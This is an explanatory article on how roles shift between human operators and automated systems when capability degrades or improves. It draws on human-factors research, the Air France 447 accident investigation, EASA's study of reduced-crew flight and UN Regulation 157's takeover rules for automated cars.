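# Changing the roles of operator and autonomous system when the system's capability degrades or improves

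## Roles, capability and what has to be agreed when capability changes

When heavy rain keeps a self-steering car from detecting the lane markings, the car sounds a chime and the driver takes the wheel. This is a handover, the transfer of a task between an autonomous system and its operator, the person who runs, supervises or backs up the system. Pilots, air traffic controllers, clinicians and patients who wear automated insulin pumps are also operators. A handover can also go from operator to system, as when the rain stops and the driver lets the car steer again.

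A role is the set of tasks a person or system is responsible for at a given moment, together with the authority to carry them out. Capability is what the system can do reliably under given conditions. The definition includes conditions because performance can fall without any part breaking. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, gives the example of a targeting system that is 98% accurate in dry weather and 93% accurate in rain. Degradation is a loss of capability. It may be sudden (a fault), situational (the rain) or slow, as when a medical model gradually becomes less suited to the patients it assesses. Enhancement is a gain in capability, usually from a software update or from learning in use.

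A change in capability does not by itself change roles. Somebody has to notice the change, decide who should now do what, and make sure the other party knows. University of Michigan's *It's the Transitions…!* (2019), a page on a research project about shared steering, reports that in aviation and other complex fields, performance breaks down more at transition points and in unusual conditions than in routine operation. One cause it names is a system transferring control without adequate warning, as happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

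### Dividing the work

The best-known early treatment of how to divide tasks between people and machines is a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, in which the psychologist Paul Fitts and his co-authors compared the abilities of each. They judged that people were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts at the right moment and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine operations, computing, and doing many things at once. Engineers drew from this comparison the rule that each task should go to whichever party did it better, and they call this assignment of tasks function allocation.

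Such a comparison is valid only while the abilities of both the operator and the system stay the same. A modern camera system recognises patterns well enough for driving, but when fog comes down, the task is better assigned to the operator for the next few minutes.

In practice, engineers have often automated whatever the technology allows and left the rest to the operator. Human-factors specialists call this the "left over" principle. The remaining tasks may not form a sensible job, and they are not chosen for how well people do them. McDermott and colleagues tell designers not to do this, and instead to study how roles adjust as users try successive versions of a system.

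A third approach describes the division of work by level of automation, meaning how much of a task the computer controls and how much the human does. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an influential scale of these levels in 1978 for remotely operated undersea robots. Other industries have since drawn up their own scales, but the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) notes that levels made for cars do not transfer directly to ships.

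For cars, the standard scale comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Three of its levels matter most for handovers:

- At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road the whole time and corrects the car when necessary.
- At level 3 the car does all the driving within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and places for which its makers designed it), and the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car asks.
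- At level 4 the car does all the driving within its operational design domain and also brings itself to a safe state if something goes wrong, so that nobody has to stand ready.

The level of driving automation determines who has to cope when the system degrades. The driver of a level 2 car may have to notice the problem unaided, the driver of a level 3 car can expect a request to take over, and a level 4 car has to cope without the driver's help.

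Levels of this kind fit a design process in which engineers decide only once how to allocate functions between human and machine. The National Academies and others provide the vocabulary, and SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a European aviation project, provides a procedure for designers who lack training in human factors. The designers first examine the existing system and its tasks, then allocate the functions, and finally assess the risks of the result.

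### The objection to levels

Critics of the scales include Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) and the US Defense Science Board (2012). According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), critics argue that the scales lack scientific grounding, keep the allocation of tasks fixed, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The last criticism is the most serious, because moving a task from a person to a machine changes the work that remains. When a car takes over steering, the driver takes on the new task of watching it steer and judging whether it is still doing so properly.

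In separate replies in 2018, the human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley argued that engineers who build a system must still specify who does what, and that a scale lets them do so explicitly, whereas the word "semi-autonomous" is vague. A scale also gives experimenters something to vary when they measure effects on workload and awareness. Using a scale does not require the level to stay fixed during operation.

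The National Academies committee regards these replies as a refutation, which seems too strong, and it relies heavily on Endsley's own studies for its account of the evidence. The replies answer the complaint about fixed allocation, but they do not show that tasks can be transferred without changing the work. They hardly need to, because a level of automation can specify who steers without specifying how hard the steering is to supervise. An engineer planning a handover must name the party responsible for each task and then ask what new task the transfer creates.

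### Allocation that changes during operation

Research on allocation during operation distinguishes adaptive automation, in which the system sets the level of automation, from adaptable automation, in which the operator sets it. An operator who makes the change can prepare for it, and may also trust the system more and stay more aware of the situation. Under pressure, however, the operator may be too busy to change anything. Gloria Calhoun's 2021 review, which the National Academies committee cites, found that studies comparing the two generally favoured adaptable automation on workload, task performance and preference, though she cautioned that there were few such studies. Other researchers have recommended a mixture of the two.

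The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US Air Force fighter aircraft is a clear case of the adaptive kind. It takes over the flight controls when the aircraft is about to hit terrain. According to McDermott and colleagues, two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other as that moment approaches, so the pilot can see how much time is left without reading a number. When the tips touch, at the last point at which the manoeuvre can still work, the aircraft pulls up. The National Academies committee reports that the system has been credited with saving several lives, and that it may make pilots complacent.

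Most of the older research on adaptive automation put periods of manual work into automated tasks to keep people engaged and maintain their skills, not to cope with a failing machine. The triggers the committee lists are set time periods, critical events, drops in human performance, physiological measurements and models of the human. Only "critical events" could obviously include a change in what the machine can do, so applying the findings to degradation requires some caution.

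### Why a task is hard to take back

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the easy and regular parts of a job and leave the operator the parts that are hard to automate, including rare emergencies. An operator who seldom does the task by hand loses the skill, and one who only watches also has less recent experience of how the process is behaving. The operator therefore steps in when the work is hardest, with the least practice, so a highly automated system may require more training than the manual system it replaced.

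Researchers describe operators as out of the loop when they have lost track of a task because the system was doing it. The National Academies committee identifies three causes: people monitor poorly over long periods and come to trust a machine that rarely fails; automated systems often give little feedback about what they are doing; and people are less engaged when they are not acting. Operators also turn their attention to other things, as automation is partly intended to let them do, and this makes the problem worse.

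The committee's review suggests that the harm depends on which part of the task the machine performs. Help with gathering and combining information reduces the operator's awareness least. Help with decisions may be useful if people can easily see the basis for a recommendation, though the recommendation can also bias them. A machine that performs a whole function, from collecting data to acting, puts people furthest out of the loop. Intermediate levels of automation preserve more awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to make up for the loss. Better displays are also of limited use because they help only people who are already looking at them.

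Endsley concludes from this work that the more functions a system performs, and the more reliably it performs them, the less likely its operators are to be able to take over when they must. She calls this the automation conundrum. It means that enhancing a system can make its later degradation harder for operators to handle. For example, an update that makes a car fail half as often also gives its driver half as many occasions to practise taking over, and better reasons to look away, so the driver may become less capable as a fallback.

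### Ability, authority and responsibility

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, offer a rule for deciding whether a given division of roles is acceptable. They define ability as having the means or skill to perceive, to choose an adequate action or to act, and they count resources such as time and tools as part of it. Authority is what a person or machine may do. Responsibility is what that party must answer for, although in the case of a machine the people and organisations behind it carry the responsibility. The rule puts the three in order:

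responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A party should be responsible for a task only if it has the authority to carry it out, and should have that authority only if it can perform the task. If a machine's ability falls, its authority should fall too, and another party must take over the authority it loses. Flemisch and colleagues borrow the term mandatory transition for this case. In a discretionary transition, one party takes control because it judges itself more capable or safer. Many enhancements lead to discretionary transitions. Ability sets an upper limit on authority but no lower limit, so a system that has improved may receive more authority but need not.

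The same rule applies to the human in a handover, because ability includes having enough time to act. A skilled driver with one second to react lacks the ability to take over, so a design that passes responsibility to that driver breaks the rule. In one of their illustrations, the machine can handle up to 80% of the control, and the human can handle any share. In a second, harder situation, the human also needs substantial help, and the only workable divisions give the human between 20% and 40% of the control. The percentages are illustrative, but they show that a change in conditions can rule out full manual control as well as full automation.

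Designers sometimes break the rule on purpose. In HAVEit, a European project on highly automated vehicles in which the framework was put to use, the vehicle could take over in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. The driver nonetheless kept the authority to override it, because the law of the time required that. <br>

### Six steps in a change of roles

A complete change of roles, in a cockpit, a car or a hospital, has six steps.

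1. **Detect or predict the change.** A fault monitor may report a failed sensor, or a map may show that the motorway on which the car can drive itself ends in two kilometres. Prediction allows advance notice, an announcement made before the capability changes. Slow drift is the hardest case, since no single moment sets off an alarm.
2. **Announce it.** The announcement may be information only, or it may be a takeover request, a signal that asks the operator to resume a task. The interval between the announcement and the moment at which the operator must be in control is the time budget.
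3. **Obtain agreement.** The operator accepts, refuses or fails to answer. If nobody takes over, the system needs a fallback, such as a controlled stop.
4. **Transfer the task.** Authority and responsibility should move together with the physical control.
5. **Confirm the transfer.** Each party needs evidence that the other has the same understanding of who is now in control.
6. **Return the task later.** The rain stops, the sensor recovers or engineers repair the model, and somebody has to decide whether the earlier division of roles should come back.

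In HAVEit, the vehicle issued its takeover request before it reached the limit of its ability, and it kept control until there were clear signs that the driver had taken over: hands on the steering wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a press of the button for a lower level of automation. Flemisch and colleagues call this an interlocked transition. If the driver did not respond in time, the vehicle stopped safely and stayed there until the driver took over.

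The interlock guards against the case where nobody steers because the driver believes the car is steering while the car's software has recorded the driver as in control. A button press can cause this error, because the driver may assume the exchange is complete when the car has not been able to accept it. The opposite error, in which both steer at once, annoys drivers but is easier to correct. Drivers in the HAVEit tests understood the transitions well, but a driver who understands a request to take over may still need several seconds before driving safely.

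Pilots do the fifth step aloud. One says "I take control" and the other answers "You have it", so neither has to infer the transfer from the aircraft's movement.

The sixth step gets less attention than the others. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a remote vehicle that loses its communication link and reboots when the link comes back. They recommend that the system indicate when the link is about to return, so that the operator can prepare to intervene.

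### Agreement reached in advance

Designers and regulators do most of the negotiating in the third step before the system is switched on, although researchers often describe this step as a negotiation between human and machine. Flemisch and colleagues likewise note that, in their own framework, the people who develop and evaluate a system determine who may do what, usually before it operates or after an accident.

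The HAVEit design team settled beforehand when the vehicle could start a shift of control. It could start a shift towards the driver when it met conditions that it could not handle or detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. It could start a shift towards itself when an emergency required braking or when the driver ignored a takeover request after escalating alarms. In every other situation it could only propose a change. Drowsy or distracted drivers were given more control because they were still responsible for the driving and so had to come back to it, although it seems backwards to give more work to somebody who is paying too little attention.

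A working agreement is a general form of such rules. According to the personal website rmednitzer, Robert Gutzwiller and three colleagues formalised it in 2017 as a design pattern that defines in advance how tasks are allocated, when a task changes hands, and under what conditions the human may override the machine. For example, an agreement for a drone control room might let the software recalculate routes on its own whenever the operator has several tasks waiting, but require the operator's approval for any route that leaves a given area. Air traffic control units have similar letters of agreement with each other, which specify where one unit passes an aircraft to the next.

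Agreeing in advance on how roles will change makes the change faster. An operator with eight seconds to act has no time to discuss terms, but with an agreement already in place, the operator and the system need only exchange a signal and an acknowledgement. However, the agreement covers only the changes that people foresaw when they wrote it.

Operators and systems rarely negotiate a new division of roles on the spot. Software agents built on language models could make this more common, because they can clarify a goal or ask for authorisation in ordinary conversation. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* found no systematic set of design guidelines for such agents in the existing literature and proposes 24, based partly on a workshop with 15 experts.

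### What designers are asked to provide

The 2018 MITRE guide turns much of this research into requirements that a project can put into a specification. Three apply directly to changes in capability. The system must notify the operator when the level of automation changes, because both may then have different responsibilities. It must direct the operator's attention to an event early enough for the operator to intervene effectively. It must also tell the operator when its abilities do not match the task.

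A system should degrade gracefully, so that people have time to recover, and should keep itself safe if no operator is present. McDermott and colleagues contrast two cases. In one, a communication link fails without warning. In the other, the system reports early signs of trouble, predicts where the vehicle will be, and estimates when contact will resume.

The guide lists requirements without showing how to meet them. In its method for adapting the list to a project, analysts interview at least three to five experienced people in each role, for about ninety minutes each, and write specific requirements from the notes. Some entries conflict. One is that designers should keep the automation subordinate to the operator at all times, while another is that they should consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions.

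The requirement to report a mismatch between ability and task is the most demanding of the three, because the system must measure its own competence in conditions its designers may never have tested. The requirement for early warning is easier to state in engineering terms, but "enough time" doesn't specify how long. The UN rule for automated cars specifies ten seconds, but only for one kind of vehicle.

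## Air France 447: control returned to pilots without notice

The autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected in cruise, and the pilots had to take over at once. The aircraft, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took almost two years to find the flight recorders on the seabed. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, uses the recordings to reconstruct the flight almost second by second.

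### Control laws and airspeed

A330 pilots steer with side-sticks. Computers receive the stick movements as electrical signals and use a set of rules, called a control law, to calculate how far to move each control surface. Normal law applies when everything works. When the computers detect certain faults, they switch to alternate law or direct law, which have fewer safeguards.

| Control law | What the side-stick commands | Protections |
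|---|---|---|
| Normal | In pitch, a load factor (how many g the aircraft pulls); in roll, a rate of roll | Limits on pitch and bank angle, load factor, high speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate | In pitch, a load factor as before; in roll, a rate of roll (alternate 1) or the roll surfaces directly (alternate 2) | Fewer limits; a stall warning replaces the angle-of-attack protection |
| Direct | The position of the control surfaces | None; the stall warning remains |

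The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, because the computers keep the angle below the limit. In alternate or direct law it can stall, and the pilots instead get a warning consisting of a voice repeating "stall", a cricket sound and a light. A change from normal to alternate law therefore shifts the task of preventing a stall from the computers to the pilots. The A330's instruments did not display the angle of attack, and in ordinary flight at cruising speed the angle was only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggered the warning.

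The flight-control computers derive airspeed from three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Each probe supplies an independent system. The computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. They discard a speed that deviates from the other two, and if the remaining two then diverge, they discard both and switch to alternate 2. They also switch if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in one second. This arrangement works well when one probe is faulty, but it cannot supply a correct speed when ice crystals block all three within seconds of each other.

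### From disconnection to impact

At 02:01:58 UTC the captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge of the aircraft. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 807 hours on the type, and the monitoring pilot, who had taken the captain's seat, had 4,479. The captain had implicitly made the pilot flying his deputy before the other co-pilot woke up, and he gave no instructions for crossing the storm area ahead. According to the BEA, leadership passed to the monitoring pilot once the trouble began, without either man saying so.

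At 02:10:05, with the probes probably blocked by ice crystals, the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate 2. A loud alarm signalled the disconnection, and the pilot flying said "I have the controls". The alarm made clear that somebody had to fly by hand, but it didn't indicate the cause. There was no equally noticeable signal that the pilots now also had to prevent a stall. A text message reported the change of law, but the BEA thinks it likely that neither pilot had noticed the change at this point.

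In those first seconds, the pilot flying should have had little to do by hand beyond correcting a roll of about eight degrees to the right, caused by a gust. The BEA simulated the flight without any stick inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only slight changes in pitch and altitude. Instead, the pilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop in roll and also pulled back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds and started a climb.

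The autothrust disconnected a few seconds after the autopilot. The engines stayed at their existing power, and a message and a repeated chime indicated that a pilot had to set the power by hand. The speed shown on the left-hand display had fallen from about 275 knots to 60. The pilots had to infer from readings like this that the airspeed measurement had failed, because three seconds after the disconnection the screen that lists faults and remedies (the ECAM) showed nothing that pointed to airspeed. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum. The BEA notes that this could lead a crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger, and to raise the nose more or less by instinct.

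The function that changed the control law was designed to react to events such as the icing of several probes. A diagnosis was therefore available on board, but no display explicitly showed it to the pilots.

The monitoring pilot worked out for himself what had happened. At 02:10:16 he said "we've lost the speeds", and then mentioned alternate law. The crew's role was now to carry out the procedure for unreliable airspeed: switch off the remaining automatic functions, set a memorized pitch angle and engine power, and then look up more exact values in a table. Neither pilot began the procedure. The monitoring pilot read out the ECAM messages in no clear order, noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

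The flight directors, crossbars on each pilot's display that show how to move the nose to follow a chosen path, complicated this. They disappeared when too few speeds agreed and reappeared, without any action by the crew, whenever two speeds agreed again. When they reappeared at 02:10:26, they guided the pilots to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, and from 02:10:42 at 1,400. A function that had just failed had partly resumed while the pilots were still trying to work out what was wrong. The procedure required the pilots to switch the directors off. Nobody knows whether the pilot flying followed the bars, because he never said what he was trying to do.

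By 02:10:36 the left-hand display was showing the correct speed again, 223 knots, after 29 seconds of wrong readings. The original degradation was ending, but the aircraft was slow, high and still climbing. At 02:10:51 the stall warning began sounding continuously. The pilots now needed to lower the nose to reduce the angle of attack and, under the procedure of the time, apply full power. The pilot flying applied full power but pulled the nose up. Over the next minute the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface at the tail, moved to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then began to fall.

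At 02:11:37 the monitoring pilot said "controls to the left" and took priority for his own side-stick. The handover failed because the pilot flying took priority back almost immediately and said nothing, although pilots normally confirm a handover aloud. Five seconds later the captain returned. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet and losing 10,000 feet a minute, and its wings were meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. At that moment the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped.

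The captain and the two co-pilots now had to diagnose the stall from the remaining instruments. At 02:12:02 the pilot flying said he had no more displays, and the monitoring pilot agreed that they had no valid indications. About 1 minute 45 seconds later, both co-pilots moved their side-sticks at the same time, and the pilot flying told his colleague to take the controls. Ground-proximity warnings sounded from 02:14:17, including an instruction to pull up. The recordings end at 02:14:28, 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

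### Why the stall warning misled

When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the A330's computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the stall warning cannot sound. The aircraft's designers reasoned that the sensors need enough airflow to measure correctly, and that without it the warning might sound when nothing was wrong. They had not allowed for an aircraft so deeply stalled at high altitude that its measured airspeed fell below the limit.

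On flight 447, the stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, while the stall was getting worse. At about 02:12:17, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot judging his actions by the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall. But the pattern was not consistent. The warning sounded ten more times after 02:11:45, and the BEA matched two of these to nose-up inputs.

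In the first seconds, the same icing that gave the pilots the task of preventing a stall had already weakened the warning meant to help them do it. The angle of attack at which the warning sounds depends on the Mach number, the speed relative to that of sound, and is larger at low speed. With all three probes iced, the measured Mach number was far too low, so the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees and the warning cut out. The pilots heard two bursts of less than a second each, at 02:10:10 and 02:10:13, and the monitoring pilot asked "What is that?" The second burst should have continued until about 02:10:15, and the warning should then have sounded again.

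None of this explains how the stall began. From 02:10:51 the stall warning sounded correctly for 54 seconds, and the crew did not respond by lowering the nose. The BEA cites research that found people under heavy workload can fail to register an alarm, and tend to trust what they see over what they hear when the two conflict. The BEA also found that crews in similar incidents had often heard the stall warning and thought it irrelevant.

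### Causes and the dispute over them

The BEA's account begins with inconsistent airspeed measurements, which disconnected the autopilot and changed the control law. Inappropriate control inputs then destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure. The monitoring pilot noticed the deviation late, and the pilot flying did not correct it enough. The crew did not recognise the approach to the stall or the stall itself.

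Nearly all of these are things the crew did or failed to do, so *The Final Chapter*, an article in the American aviation magazine *Flying*, read the report as mainly about crew training and expectations. The BEA's human-factors group also asked whether a different crew would have behaved the same way, and concluded that for the first few seconds it largely would have. The group considered surprise normal in any crew, and attributed the first large inputs to shock, the unusual control law and the lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It found it harder to explain why the pilot flying kept raising the nose.

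In thirteen similar incidents on A330s and A340s, the autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine. The BEA found no sign that any crew had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, even from memory, and four crews had not identified the problem. Some crews interviewed about such incidents said a procedure for "unreliable" speeds did not seem to apply, because they were certain the speeds were wrong. Yet all thirteen aircraft stayed within their flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes in which they can fly safely, and every crew got the autopilot back. In one incident, the loss of reliable airspeed readings lasted three minutes and twenty seconds.

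In 2003, the two pilots of an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM both pulled back on their sticks when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and set off the stall warning several times. They responded to the warnings by pushing the nose down strongly, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

All three pilots of flight 447 had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous year or so, but the exercise took place below 10,000 feet and produced no fault messages. Air France pilots said that it involved little or no surprise. Stall training was also at low altitude. The Airbus training manual stated that the aircraft's protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. This holds only in normal law, because pilots need that skill when the protections are lost.

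The BEA made 41 safety recommendations to aviation authorities in several countries. They cover pilot training, flight simulators, the replacement of a captain who goes to rest, cockpit design, certification, how manufacturers and regulators learn from incidents, flight recorders, air traffic control, and search and rescue. This range suggests that the BEA did not think better pilots alone would prevent another such accident.

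French courts have disagreed about responsibility for the crash. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter because, although it found that they had made mistakes, nobody could prove that these caused the crash. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000. *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible", and that the presiding judge said the first court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that Air France was accused of not training crews for iced probes, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines or ensure such training. Both companies, which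 have blamed pilot error throughout, said they would appeal. A French pilots' union welcomed the verdict.

It is hard to blame the accident solely on the handover, because crews in the thirteen other incidents received the same kind of handover and kept control. It is also hard to blame only the pilots, because those other crews did not follow the procedure either, and several misunderstood what had happened. The design and the training made a confused response likely. Repeated nose-up inputs then stalled the aircraft, and the warning logic made the stall harder to recognise.

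### Was advance notice possible?

An automatic warning a few minutes ahead would have been difficult. Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe and collect inside it, so no ice is visible. Crews in the similar incidents had not seen significant radar returns on their chosen path. Recorded air temperatures rose by ten to twenty degrees in most of those incidents, but the rise only sometimes came before the airspeed readings went wrong, so it would be a weak basis for an alarm.

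The crew could have warned each other that the speed readings might fail, and agreed who would fly if they did, and at what pitch and power. Agreeing this would have taken less than a minute. At 00:31 the airline's dispatcher had reported storm clouds on the route. The pilots discussed the area several times, and at 02:06 the pilot flying told the cabin crew to expect turbulence in two minutes, but nobody mentioned a possible loss of speed readings. Air France had given its pilots access to information about earlier incidents, but the BEA judged that this was not enough to make crews treat blocked probes as a threat in cruise. The BEA also notes that the captain could have delayed his rest by about fifteen minutes, until the aircraft had crossed the area.

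Unlike the crew, the industry had years of warning about the A330's speed probes. In 2001 the French civil aviation authority ordered airlines to replace one type of probe on their A330s after reports of fluctuating or missing speed readings. In September 2007 Airbus recommended a newer Thales probe, which it described as better in severe icing, but it dropped the mention of icing when it revised the recommendation in November 2008. Thales's own wind-tunnel comparison in February 2009 found that the newer probe did perform better, although no tunnel could reproduce all the conditions of flight.

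Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 cases in cruise in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes, nine of them in 2008. Airbus could not explain the increase. It classified the failure as "major", so it did not have to notify the regulator of each case, and it kept this classification because the systems had worked as designed every time. The classification also assumed that crews were trained in the procedure. Airbus was therefore relying on pilots as the fallback, but the systems' performance did not show that pilots could handle the failure.

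In September 2008 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) learned that the airline Air Caraïbes had decided to replace the probes on all its A330s after two such events. The agency reviewed the matter with Airbus in December and March. On 30 March 2009, two months before the accident, it wrote that replacement did not need to be mandatory.

The system could also have announced the failure more clearly when it happened, since its monitoring function had already reacted to the loss of reliable speed readings. A message that the airspeed was unreliable would have spared the pilots from working out the cause while they took back control, though it would not have given them more time.

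### Letting one pilot rest

Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed the opposite change of roles, with automation doing more and pilots less. Under extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one could sleep during long periods of the cruise while the other flew alone. The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for this, and that advanced systems could be combined with new procedures and training. EASA describes the idea as a step towards more autonomous flight and potentially towards single-pilot operations, in which one pilot would fly the whole way. It expects the benefits to include efficiency and safety.

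EASA set a demanding condition for this discretionary transition by requiring flights with one pilot awake to be at least as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. On Air France 447, the captain reached the cockpit 52 seconds after the monitoring pilot first called him, and by then the aircraft had stalled. A pilot alone in cruise would have to fly, diagnose the fault and wake a colleague, with nobody else there to notice a climb or a lost speed reading. Having two pilots did not save flight 447, but the monitoring pilot did notice both problems, and any replacement for him would have to do at least that.

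EASA began the project in 2021 and commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, according to the British magazine FLYER. The researchers had to develop a framework for assessing the risks and examine the main hazards and measures that might reduce them. EASA asked them to consider normal and abnormal conditions in cruise. They compared the proposal with present practice, in which two pilots fly together but one may occasionally take a short controlled rest in the seat. They made only a preliminary analysis of flights operated by a single pilot throughout.

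The final report, published in June 2025, concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). The trade publication AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current technology could not adequately reduce: pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the absence of a colleague to cross-check. Most of these concern the pilot rather than the automation. A more capable autopilot does not by itself keep a lone pilot awake, and it may leave that pilot with less to do.

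AFM's headline goes further than the study. The researchers found that equivalent safety had not been shown, so a different cockpit might still achieve it. AFM mentions "smart cockpit" technology as the next subject of research. The international pilots' federation IFALPA is more sceptical. In a paper for the assembly of the UN's civil aviation organisation, it argued that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot make up for the loss of one pilot, and it doubted whether the new risks could ever be made tolerable.

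EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, January 2025). After the study, EASA paused its efforts to authorise single-pilot operations. In *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), AFM expected Airbus to continue its own research. Under the timetable set in 2025, the proposal remains undecided in 2026, and large airliners in Europe still fly with two pilots on duty in cruise.

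## Automated cars that must give notice, and hands-free cars that need not

European regulators have postponed deciding whether one airline pilot may fly while the other sleeps. Since January 2021, however, a UN regulation has let a car's only driver stop watching the road, provided that the car gives notice when the driver needs to take over. Hands-free level 2 cars, which are not required to give such notice, are far more common.

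The duty to give notice comes from *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver, which puts them at level 3 on the SAE scale. Drivers can activate them only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original rules allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since 4 January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. A car that drives itself faster than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes on its own to reach a safe stopping place. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation.

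While the system is on, it must handle every situation, including its own failures, and detect when it has to hand control back. When manufacturers apply for approval, they declare the types of situation that will lead to a handover.

### Planned events, unplanned events and failures

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. Its timing depends on how early the car can know about the problem.

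A planned event is one known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. The car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. An unplanned event is unknown in advance but likely to happen at some point, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle or a load falling off a lorry. The car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. It must do the same after any failure that keeps it from meeting the regulation.

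The demand begins with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Films and other entertainment on the car's own displays stop immediately. Within four seconds, the warning must become more urgent and include something the driver can feel. Meanwhile the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

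The ten seconds therefore set the earliest time the fallback can begin. Researchers have used simulators to study the separate question of how long drivers need.

At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres every second, so it covers about 333 metres in ten seconds, 133 of them before the warning has to escalate. If nobody responds and the car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 139 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). For a planned event the demand must then come at least 472 metres ahead, or about 18 seconds before the car comes to rest. The same arithmetic gives these distances at other speeds:

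| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Minimum notice for a planned event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 120 km/h | 333 m | 139 m | 472 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The figures are for a car that holds its speed during the demand. It would need less room if it slowed down during that time, and more if it braked more gently at the end.

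Unplanned events leave no such margin. If a car travelling at 120 km/h detects that the lane markings end 150 metres ahead, it reaches that point in four and a half seconds, just after the warning escalates. It then has to keep driving without markings for the rest of the ten seconds. The regulation makes this less dangerous by requiring the car to limit its speed to what its sensors and the weather allow at that moment. At any speed up to that limit, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. It therefore has to slow down in fog, whether or not the driver takes over.

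If a collision is imminent, there is no time to demand that the driver take over, so the car brakes hard or swerves by itself. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the car may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed.

The ten-second rule does not apply to a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the brakes or the power supply. The car may then start the fallback at once. The regulation allows for the possibility that the system no longer meets its requirements in this state, and requires only that it aim to transfer control safely to the driver. The driver could get as little warning as the pilots of flight 447, but manufacturers may use the exception only for failures that are very unlikely or that would also affect a human driver.

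### Checking that the driver can respond

A takeover request works only if somebody in the driving seat can respond, so the car must check that the driver is present and available. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of a control that only the driver can reach. If it has found fewer than two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

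A driver who falls asleep just after the last sign could go 30 seconds before a warning, 15 more before a demand and another 10 before the car begins to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 120 km/h travels 1.8 kilometres. Such a delay is tolerable only if the car can drive itself in the meantime.

Availability is a lower standard than attention, since a driver watching a film can still count as available. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand to take over, the system may switch off only after confirming that the driver is also attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road ahead. This is an interlocked transition like the one in HAVEit, but it also uses the driver's gaze as evidence. A driver who steers firmly enough can still override the system.

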